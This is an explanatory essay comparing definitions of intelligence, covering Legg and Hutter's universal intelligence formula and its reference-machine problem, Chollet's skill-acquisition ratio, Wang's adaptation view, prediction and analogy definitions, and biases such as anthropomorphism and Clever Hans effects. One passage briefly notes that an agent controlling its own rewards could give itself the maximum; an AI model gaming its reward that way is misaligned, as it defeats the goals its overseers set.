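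A third kind of unevenness is relative to other models. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths and software, and its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well at maths as expected of a model scoring 160 overall. Such a model is uneven compared with other models, regardless of what people find difficult.

Language models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team think it inconsistent to say both. If every model scored exactly 40 points higher on maths than on office work, each model's profile would be very uneven. Yet the models would come in the same order on both tests, and a single factor would account for all the differences between them.

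## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

An average over tasks depends on who chose the tasks and the weights. In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed a definition, which they called universal intelligence, that was meant to remove those choices. It covers every task that a computer program could set, and the length of the program determines how much the task counts. It is still the most developed attempt to define intelligence without mentioning humans.

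### From 70 definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. One psychologist calls intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and another calls it "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Three features recur in the collection. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combine these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

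In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter deliberately leave reasoning, planning and learning out of their definition. They explain that these abilities help an agent succeed, so a measure of success will reflect them anyway, along with useful abilities that humans lack. The psychologists in the collection were mostly describing people, so the definition still starts from the human example, but its unit of measurement and its requirements don't come from humans.

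### The formula, piece by piece

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, sees the result, and gets a reward if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Like a treat in animal training, the reward lets a tester set a task without explaining it.

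The value $V$ is the total reward that an agent $\pi$ can expect in an environment $\mu$:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen.

If we compare agents by adding up their rewards, the ranking can depend on how many rounds we count. An agent that immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 a round has about 90 after 100 rounds. Another might experiment for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earn 1.0 every round. It has only 36 after 100 rounds, but after 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to decide how much the future should count, so they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment's rewards then determine how much the future counts, and $V$ always lies between 0 and 1.

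They include every environment of this kind whose behaviour a computer could calculate, including the odds where chance is involved. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question:

$$K(\mu) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = \mu\}$$

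Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs $p$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print "0" a trillion times. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself would produce it.

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its values over the whole set $E$ of environments:

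$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next term is 58, which would be marked wrong even though the formula fits the data. If preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, doing so should raise an agent's score on average, and it will if the measure gives simple environments most of the weight.

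Any weighting scheme must also give very complex environments very little weight, because the total weight is finite and the number of environments is infinite. But a scheme could still give most of the weight to programs of about 1,000 bits, so halving the weight with each added bit depends on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Whatever their justification, unequal weights mean that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply, because those theorems treat all problems as equally likely.

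The weights depend only on how hard an environment is to describe, which is different from how hard it is to succeed in. For example, an enormously complicated environment might give the full reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing would be as good as any other policy.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, and higher still if it remembers two rounds instead of one or looks two rounds ahead. Deep Blue ranks below even the basic table-keeper because it only plays chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. At the top is AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights them by simplicity and by how well they fit what it has seen, and picks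 the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but they think people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects the definition as "not feasible", because nothing with finite resources could do well in so many environments. That would be a good objection if the definition set a target, but universal intelligence is a scale, and nobody has to be able to reach the top of a scale for it to be useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a hypothetical continuum with AIXI at the upper end, and so does not have to say exactly where AGI begins.

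### Changing the reference machine

The reference machine $U$ amounts to a programming language, and a program's length depends on the language. A program that plays chess takes many lines in most languages, but someone could design a language in which a single symbol means "play chess".

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent P earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, while agent Q earns 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. On one reference machine A has complexity 1 and B has complexity 3, so

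$$\Upsilon(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.1) = 0.4625$$

$$\Upsilon(Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.8) = 0.2$$

On another machine the complexities are the other way round. Then

$$\Upsilon(P) = \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 0.1625$$

$$\Upsilon(Q) = \tfrac{1}{8}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) = 0.425$$

P was more than twice as intelligent as Q and is now less than half as intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

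A well-known theorem seems to help. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first gets an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the longer of the two interpreters has $c$ bits, switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most $c$ bits. This makes Kolmogorov complexity nearly objective for large objects, because a difference of a hundred bits hardly matters for a file whose complexity is a million bits.

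But a difference of $c$ bits in complexity changes the weight by a factor of $2^c$. In the example $c$ is only 2, so each weight changes by a factor of four, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The theorem guarantees that P stays ahead only if P's score is more than $2^{2c}$ times Q's, or 16 times here. With an interpreter of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, P's score would have to be more than $2^{200}$ times Q's, or roughly $10^{60}$ times. A fixed number of bits matters most for short programs, which also dominate the score.

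Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be large enough to make the score "entirely subjective".

One of their proofs starts from AIXI's first move, say "left". Some environment never rewards an agent that starts with "left" and gives the maximum reward to an agent that starts with anything else. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and divides the rest among all the others. On that machine AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine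 on which its score is as close to the maximum as you like.

AIXI uses a reference machine in its own reasoning too, and a bad one can cripple it. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives a high weight to an environment they call dogmatic. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never departs from the policy, it never learns that its rewards would have continued if it had. A system that only predicts a sequence doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next term whatever it guessed and can correct its predictions.

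A further theorem by Leike and Hutter shows that, when all computable environments are included, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would score higher under any weights. Wherever two agents would act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment so that nobody would have to select the tasks, but this also means that changing the weights can reverse any comparison.

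### Attempts at repair

Nobody has managed to say which machines are natural, so we can't exclude these strange ones just by requiring a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive a stable distribution over universal machines from how likely they are to simulate one another, given the lengths of their interpreters, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the requirement isn't very strict. If the dogmatic threat only has to work on an agent that expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine can run ordinary programs with just ten extra bits.

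Another idea is to require symmetry, for example by choosing a machine on which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats such conditions as candidates for a desirable property, but concedes that such properties are elusive. The one-half rule alone doesn't exclude the rigged machine above, because if "left" and "right" are the only moves, a random agent picks the rewarded move half the time. A stricter rule could give every environment the same weight as its mirror image with rewards reversed. That would cancel the rigging, but it wouldn't determine how much A should count compared with B.

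So far these repairs rule out some absurd choices but don't identify a correct one. Legg and Hutter expected that most languages programmers actually use would give the same ranking of two very different agents by intelligence. That may still be true, but it is a guess, and the theorem about constants gives it very little support.

### Objections that would remain

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could compute the score. Proving that a program is the shortest that does a job means ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite set of checks can establish that. If they defined it by such a set of checks instead, someone could construct a patterned sequence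 that passed them all.

The weights also mean that the situations people and machines are in have almost no effect on the score. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, as much as 125 characters of text, has a weight of about $10^{-301}$. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. Running a hospital is presumably more complex than that. The formula doesn't establish that success in simple environments carries over to hospitals. It may, but that is an empirical claim, which a defender can support by arguing that an agent that copes with very many tiny puzzles must have a flexible way of learning that should work in hospitals too.

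Legg and Hutter concede that the universe doesn't contain ready-made rewards. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain comes from the person, not the stove. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they include it in the environment for convenience. In practice, a tester has to find something that works as a reward for the subject. If a dog doesn't care for the biscuits, its low score isn't evidence about its intelligence.

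Ng (2025) objects in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that the framework doesn't fit some systems, such as programs that generate pictures, which often have no clear environment, goal or reward. One could treat each request as an environment and the user's rating as the reward, but then a person would be deciding what counts as success. The objection is also relevant to whether intelligence needs goals at all, which the definition assumes without proof.

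### The anytime test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The most ambitious design came from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), who, in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test for any person, animal, machine or extraterrestrial, at any level of intelligence and any speed. A tester should be able to stop this "anytime test" at any moment and have a rough score, which would become more accurate with more time.

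Most computable environments would be useless in such a test, so the ones used must meet certain conditions. An environment's rewards must depend on the agent's actions. It must respond to those actions immediately, because the test would run out of time if the first million moves had no effect. It must also be balanced, so that an agent doesn't score well just by being there.

They also replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable. A standard substitute, due to Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

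$$Kt = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)\}$$

where $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps the program takes. A short program that runs for centuries no longer counts as simple, and a search for the best program can give up on slow ones.

The test adapts to the subject, much as an optician moves to smaller letters when a patient reads the large ones easily. This saves time. It also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does, which partly answers the complaint about tiny puzzles. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the test measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments. Five years later, Leike and Hutter showed how demanding that condition is. The AGI Society still lists the test among the proposed tests for AGI.

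### What people still have to choose

A person has to pick the reference machine, and a different pick can reverse the ranking of two agents. People also picked the metre, but that doesn't make height subjective, because a tower that is taller than another in metres is also taller in feet. Picking a reference machine is more like choosing the events in a decathlon, where adding a throw and dropping a run can change who wins.

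The choice of machine doesn't have to favour humans, which is a real strength of the definition. Once the machine is fixed, the formula applies to an octopus or a computer exactly as it applies to a person, and it would do so if humans had never existed. Human choices matter much more when someone wants to calculate a score. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, starts from Legg and Hutter's sum, notes that it is "practically uncomputable", and replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks. Someone has to set those weights, which is the problem Majumdar raised.

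In the newest proposal, *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) openly accepts a human standard by using a language model as the reference machine. Programs are then descriptions in ordinary language, and a description takes more bits the less probable it is under the model. For example, the list "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" continues clockwise round the Mediterranean. An idealised computer with no built-in knowledge would need a very long program containing the names and a map to express that rule, but a model trained on human writing needs only a few words.

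Small models can rate the difficulty of such questions before any system can solve them. In a trial with twelve language models, more complex questions were harder (a correlation of −0.79), and the models' scores correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's index. The test measures only part of what Legg and Hutter defined, because it covers continuing sequences but not acting in an environment. Hernández-Orallo also describes the method as "fixing the representations to human culture", so a visitor from another planet, however intelligent, would find the list of countries about as predictable as random names.

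## Intelligence as learning, adaptation or prediction

Legg and Hutter left learning out of their definition because they expected an agent's success to reflect it. Other researchers think success is the wrong measure of intelligence. Someone who orders dinner in Finnish after a week with a phrasebook has arguably shown more intelligence than a Finn who does it perfectly, because of how each acquired the ability.

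### Skill and what it costs

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made the best-known proposal of this kind in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The calculation takes account of the system's priors (the knowledge it started with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it met in that experience. Skill alone is a poor guide because, as ARC Prize explains, developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" it. In simplified form,

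$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{generalisation achieved}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full version averages ratios like this over all the tasks in the range.

Suppose Anna and Ben learn a new card game and end up playing equally well, each achieving 10 units of generalisation. Anna started with 20 units of relevant knowledge and needed 30 units of practice. Ben started with 100 and needed 400. Anna scores 10/50, or 0.2, and Ben scores 10/500, or 0.02. Even if Ben had achieved twice as much, he would have scored only 0.04. It makes no difference whether Ben read about the game beforehand or learned everything by playing, because the formula adds prior knowledge and practice together.

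To measure generalisation, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. He gives more credit for a skill when the task has a high generalisation difficulty:

$$GD = \frac{K(\text{solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{K(\text{solution})}$$

The denominator is the length of the shortest program that does the task. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution starting from the best solution to the training examples. If the task takes 200 bits from scratch but only 50 more bits given the training solution, the difficulty is 0.25. If the training solution already does the whole task, the difficulty is close to 0 and the system gets almost no credit.

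These lengths depend on the programming language, as they did for universal intelligence, and the choice of language can affect the result just as drastically. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) gives the example of a task whose difficulty is 1/100, or 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, so a task that required almost no generalisation now appears to require nearly the maximum.

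Someone could choose a language with very little knowledge built in. Gurevich accepts this, but adds that no computer can calculate the lengths, or even be sure of getting within a fixed distance of them. He doesn't think this matters much to Chollet, who proves no theorems with the mathematics and could present the same idea without it. That seems right, since the card game makes sense without any programs. But it does mean the definition is less exact than it looks, and in practice nobody has a unit for adding what Ben knew to what he practised.

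### A human starting point

To compare a person with a machine fairly, Chollet has to know what the person started with. He relies on research into core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire soon after birth. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler describe four systems of core knowledge, for objects, number, space and the actions of agents, and suggest a fifth for social partners. Babies, for example, treat the world as divided into separate things, some of which pursue goals. The ARC puzzles are meant to require only core knowledge, so a developer can give a machine roughly the same start.

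An octopus may start with quite different assumptions, which would make Chollet's puzzles unfair to it. Chollet accepts this. He deliberately chose a human range of tasks because he wanted to measure human-like general intelligence and didn't think a measure could cover every possible problem. Some restriction is hard to avoid, since Legg and Hutter included every computable environment and a change of reference machine can reverse their rankings.

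*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this approach may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The objection applies more to the tests than to the definition, which doesn't mention puzzles. A bigger gap between the tests and the definition is their treatment of prior learning. ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has scored nearly 100 percent with one harness, counts the moves a player makes during a game but not what the player learned beforehand. Chollet's ratio includes that learning in the denominator, and a language model has read far more than any person could.

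It is unclear how much this should reduce the model's score. Chollet means to count only knowledge that bears on the task, and most of the internet presumably doesn't help with an unfamiliar game that has no words in it. Astra learned the games very efficiently if almost none of it helps, but may be more like Ben if a lot of it does. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, but the ratio doesn't include cost.

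Leslie Valiant, who has his own theory of "educability", asked Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes. The obvious answer is quickness in learning, which teachers see every day, but this is only part of what people mean by intelligence. An eighty-year-old physicist may take months to learn a computer system that a student learns in a day, and still be the only person in the department who can find the flaw in an argument.

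### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang also separates intelligence from skill, but he bases his definition on the conditions a system works under. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when its knowledge and resources are insufficient for the problems it faces.

A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has what it needs to carry the procedure out. A calculator doing long division has both, while a doctor with an unconscious patient and no medical notes has neither. Wang also requires that the system be finite, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and must be handled in time, and that the tasks can be about anything. The economist Herbert Simon had already studied "bounded rationality",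 or decision-making with limited information and time. Wang's last condition goes further, because it stops a limited system from doing perfectly well by accepting only easy tasks.

For Wang, adapting means using past experience to deal with the future, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A driver who has learned that a road is empty on Sundays may take it and run into a marathon. The driver still adapted, because the choice was reasonable given earlier Sundays. Legg and Hutter's measure would record only a lower reward.

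On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. A fixed ability is often better, because in surroundings that never change it is simpler and wastes no effort on learning.

This raises a difficulty, because every computer program is a computation. Wang answers that each step can follow an algorithm even if there is no algorithm for the whole problem. In his reasoning system, NARS, the steps depend on what is in memory and how much time is available. If someone gives it the same problem again, its memory has changed, so it may follow different steps and reach a different answer. One could still describe everything it does from start to finish as a single computation, but that description wouldn't help anyone build or understand it.

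Wang's emphasis on limited resources puts him at odds with Legg and Hutter, whose ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable possibility. They had called adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", because people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources something uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or not, and that people don't usually admire someone for trying every possibility in turn. His view fits the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" better than theirs.

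### Five ways to resemble a person

Wang thinks every definition of AI picks out some respect in which a machine should resemble a human mind. He sorts them into five types:

- **Structure.** The machine should work like a brain inside, as in projects to simulate one.
- **Behaviour.** It should respond as a person would, as in the Turing test.
- **Capability.** It should solve the problems people can solve, such as those in ordinary jobs.
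- **Function.** It should do what the mind does, such as reason, learn, plan and perceive. Most AI textbooks have a chapter on each.
- **Principle.** It should follow the same general rule in getting from a lifetime of experience to a lifetime of actions. Wang puts his own definition here, along with Legg and Hutter's.

Wang thinks that defining intelligence by structure or behaviour ties it too closely to people, because a visitor from another planet would have neither a human brain nor human habits. Defining it by capability requires someone to decide which tasks need intelligence, and if the answer is "those only people can do", a task drops off the list as soon as a machine does it. Defining it by functions encourages researchers to build each function separately, on assumptions that make the parts hard to combine.

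Wang argues that the five approaches lead to different results, and compares them to the views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, written in eleventh-century China, in which the mountain looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. For example, a perfect model of a brain might not behave like a person, because behaviour also depends on a body and past experience.

The choice also affects whether a machine could be much more intelligent than people. If intelligence is capability, it could be, since machines keep solving more problems. Wang argues that if intelligence is a principle, a machine might be more powerful than we are but would still follow a principle we understand, so "superintelligence" would be the wrong word. This doesn't really follow, because he also says that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently or acquiring more forms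 of knowledge, and he gives no reason why people should be near the top of that scale.

### Bees and the helpless composer

In their published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with much of Wang's position but want success at tasks to count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might exclude.

Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert" as having so much knowledge, and so many back-up methods, that it never runs short. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and a running record of its own speed and direction. If one method fails it can use the others, so it rarely has insufficient resources for navigation. A "Fragile Genius" is the reverse, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed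 or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because we would struggle to find food or shelter without the technology and specialists around us.

Neither example is decisive. No known procedure reliably produces a great symphony, so the composer has to cope with insufficient knowledge when composing, though not when cooking. Bees have to learn the landmarks around their own hive, which is adaptation. And Wang defines intelligence as a *capacity*, so an expert who could adapt but never needs to would still have it.

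Wang would have to say that an expert that knows everything it needs but couldn't adapt if it had to has no intelligence, however complex its tasks. Wang can reasonably accept this result, because such an expert is much like Block's look-up table, which most people also hesitate to call intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin have a stronger argument about comparisons. If two systems adapt equally well, and one does quantum mechanics while the other looks for food, people will call the first more intelligent, and Wang's definition gives them no clear reason to.

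### Prediction, and doing something with it

Adapting to the future involves predicting it, and some researchers think prediction itself is what matters. Chen, who invented the 100-metre definition as a bad example, reviews six serious ones: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. He wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we compare two people or two machines. He concludes that defining intelligence as prediction explains a lot and is practical to test, but leaves out how predictions connect to behaviour and its benefits.

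A definition of intelligence based only on prediction would rate two neighbours equally if both foresaw a storm from a barometer but only one brought in the washing. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions, or "gainability". He also distinguishes spontaneous from reactive prediction. He hopes these concepts will explain creativity, learning and planning as well as forecasting.

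Adding benefit solves the problem of the washing, but benefit also depends on things that have little to do with intelligence. A prisoner may foresee a flood as clearly as the jailer does but be unable to leave the cell. Presumably only benefits that come from the system's own good use of a prediction should count, but they are difficult to separate from the effects of power and luck. It is also unclear who has to benefit. A weather program's storm forecast helps sailors but, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't benefit the program.

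Prediction is also an odd description of some kinds of thinking. A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers isn't about the future. Almost anything would count as prediction if the mathematician counted as predicting what a checker will find.

### More of the same kind

Ng's proposal from July 2025 is based on analogy and requires much less. Under this definition, a system is intelligent about a concept if, when given some examples of the concept, it can produce things that are also examples. The resemblance can be quite abstract. An inventor given a horse as an example of transport might come up with a car.

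Ng makes this exact with a set of judges $F$, who may be people or programs. Each judge $f$ gives every item a score from 0 to 1. If we summarise the scores by their average, written $\bar f$, the system passes at tolerance $\varepsilon$ when

$$\max_{f \in F}\left|\,\bar f(\text{originals}) - \bar f(\text{products})\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose a model draws pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The judge who is best at telling real Ghibli pictures from the model's gives the real ones an average score of 0.90 and the model's 0.85. The gap is 0.05, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.1 but fails at 0.01. The Turing test is a special case of this test, with human replies as the concept and interrogators as the judges.

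Under this definition, intelligence is specific to a concept. Ng cites an experiment in which pigeons learned within 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue as cancerous or not, with up to 95 percent accuracy. By this definition the pigeons were intelligent about the slides, even though they could not hold a conversation. The definition requires neither consciousness nor learning. Ng treats Chollet's notion of efficiency as a separate dimension, concerned with how a system moves from one set of abilities to another.

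Under this definition, a photocopier that returns exact copies of the examples is perfectly intelligent, because every judge gives the copies the same scores as the originals and the gap is zero. Ng allows systems that rely on memorising, but no one uses the word "intelligent" this broadly. Requiring the products to be new would exclude the photocopier, but someone would then have to decide how different a product must be to count as new.

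### The same six cases

The table applies five definitions to the same cases. The chess engine, like Deep Blue, doesn't learn from its games. The look-up table is Block's, which stores every sensible conversation in advance. The AI agent is a language model with a harness that lets it act and keep notes, and its network doesn't change during use. "Depends" means the verdict requires a choice that the definition leaves open. The other verdicts follow from the definitions, although those for success across environments also require agreement on a reasonable reference machine.

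| Case | Success across environments | Efficient learning | Adaptation | Prediction and benefit | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low | None | No | Depends: is winning a benefit to it? | Yes, at chess |
| Giant look-up table | As high as what it copies, until it runs out | None | No | Depends: is a stored reply a prediction? | Yes |
| Darwinian evolution | Depends: is it an agent? | Depends: is a change in a species a skill? | No | No | Yes |
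| Octopus | Some | Depends: at which tasks? | Yes | Yes | Yes, at some things |
| Newborn child | Depends: is growing up part of the agent? | Depends: over what period? | Yes | A little | Very little |
| AI agent | Some, but how much depends on the harness | Depends: how much of its training was relevant? | Depends: is the harness part of the system? | Depends: who has to benefit? | Yes, at many things |

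The definitions differ most sharply on the look-up table. Legg and Hutter's measure and Ng's depend only on output, so they can't distinguish a stored answer from one the system worked out. Chollet's and Wang's definitions exclude the table because it never learns. Chollet and Wang agree with Block that behaviour isn't enough, and their definitions don't require the inside of the machine to resemble a person.

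Defining intelligence as adaptation gives a clear answer for every case except the AI agent, largely because Wang built exclusions into the definition. Evolution adapts species to their surroundings, but Wang counts only changes that happen within a single system's lifetime and depend on its experience. Mutations occur regardless of experience, and the environment selects among them afterwards. Wang's restriction fits the way people talk, since few would call natural selection intelligent. Ng, by contrast, calls a species producing offspring an expression of intelligence.

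A definition based on present ability ranks the chess engine above the newborn, and one based on learning reverses the order. Present ability and learning are easier to confuse in adults. Wang suggests that IQ tests work on people because people start with similar abilities, so whoever solves more problems has probably learned better. But a programmer can give a computer the solutions directly, and then its score is not evidence of learning.

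Only the definition based on analogy gives a clear answer about whether the AI agent is intelligent. Ng uses a language model with a frozen network as an example of something intelligent that cannot learn. For Wang, the answer depends on what counts as the system. The network alone has a fixed ability, which he considers the opposite of intelligence. Together with its notes, the network can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and then change how it plays. Wang complained in 2019 that deep learning had trouble with this kind of piecemeal, real-time learning. If the harness deletes the notes afterwards, though, the agent starts the next game from the same place, and it's debatable whether such temporary adaptation meets Wang's definition.

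All five rely on humans to some extent, but in different ways. Universal intelligence requires someone to choose a reference machine, which doesn't have to resemble a person. Chollet takes both the starting knowledge and the range of tasks from people, and ARC Prize adds human learning efficiency as the standard for AGI. Wang uses people mainly as an example, generalising from the way they have to work. He would reject any definition that a normal person didn't meet, but an octopus can meet his without behaving like a human. Chen uses "intelligent" in the sense it has when we compare two people.

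The human element in Ng's definition comes from the concepts and the judges. Ng expects the most studied concepts to be those that serve human needs, but allows that other environments would favour different ones. The judges matter more as machines improve, because they can't measure differences smaller than their margin of error. For example, mathematicians who miss one mistake in a hundred when marking proofs can't tell a system that errs once in a thousand from one that errs once in a million.

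## Biases in comparing artificial and human minds

People can make two opposite mistakes when they compare machines with themselves. One is anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits to a non-human system without sufficient evidence, such as deciding that a chatbot is lonely because it writes well about loneliness. The other is anthropocentric bias, which means missing or dismissing an ability because it doesn't appear in the human way, such as deciding that a program can't really add because it doesn't carry digits as people do.

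### Imagining a mind behind the words

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues explain why text so easily prompts anthropomorphism. They point out that understanding language takes more than decoding words. Readers also automatically infer the writer's beliefs and intentions. If a friend writes "It's cold in here", you use what you know about them and the room to work out that they want the window shut. People make the same kind of inference about text that nobody wrote, so they will seem to find a mind behind it whether or not there is one.

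Knowing how a program works doesn't necessarily stop people from treating it like a person. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Bender's account shows that the impression of a mind is poor evidence of one. It doesn't show that the mind is absent, since people use the same process to read letters from their relatives, who do have minds. Learning more requires changing the conditions and observing what happens, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst did in Berlin with the horse Clever Hans.

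Clever Hans was a horse that belonged to a retired teacher called Wilhelm von Osten and answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a committee of experts looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then arranged for some questioners not to know the answers. For example, two people would each whisper a number for Hans to add, and neither knew the other's number. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong otherwise. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst eventually noticed that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unintentionally straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number.

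AI researchers use the term "Clever Hans", after the horse, for systems that get the right answers from an irrelevant cue. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised pictures of horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the system classified the car as a horse.

Von Osten was wrong to think Hans could add, but everybody had missed that the horse was extraordinarily good at reading small human movements, better than the committee.

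### Denying too much, and flattering ourselves

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like characteristics of other animals, or to our own animal-like ones. He argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest explanation is usually that similar processes produce the behavior. If a chimpanzee puts an arm round the loser of a fight, a biologist who rules out consolation has to explain the gesture differently from the same gesture in a human.

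This argument is much weaker for language models, which share no ancestor with us and whose training on human writing already explains why they sound like us. But de Waal's broader complaint also applies to machines, because scientists worry about overestimating other minds and rarely about underestimating them.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a related mistake he calls anthropofabulation, which is defining an ability in human-centred terms while exaggerating how well humans do. His examples from animal research include experiments that tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. People who assume human reasoning doesn't depend on such comforts won't notice the comparison is unfair.

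*Language models and psychological sciences* gives an example of how wrong this flattering view of human minds can be. About 20 percent of people believe that 400 is *more* even than 798, though a researcher might assume that any adult can tell whether a number is even.

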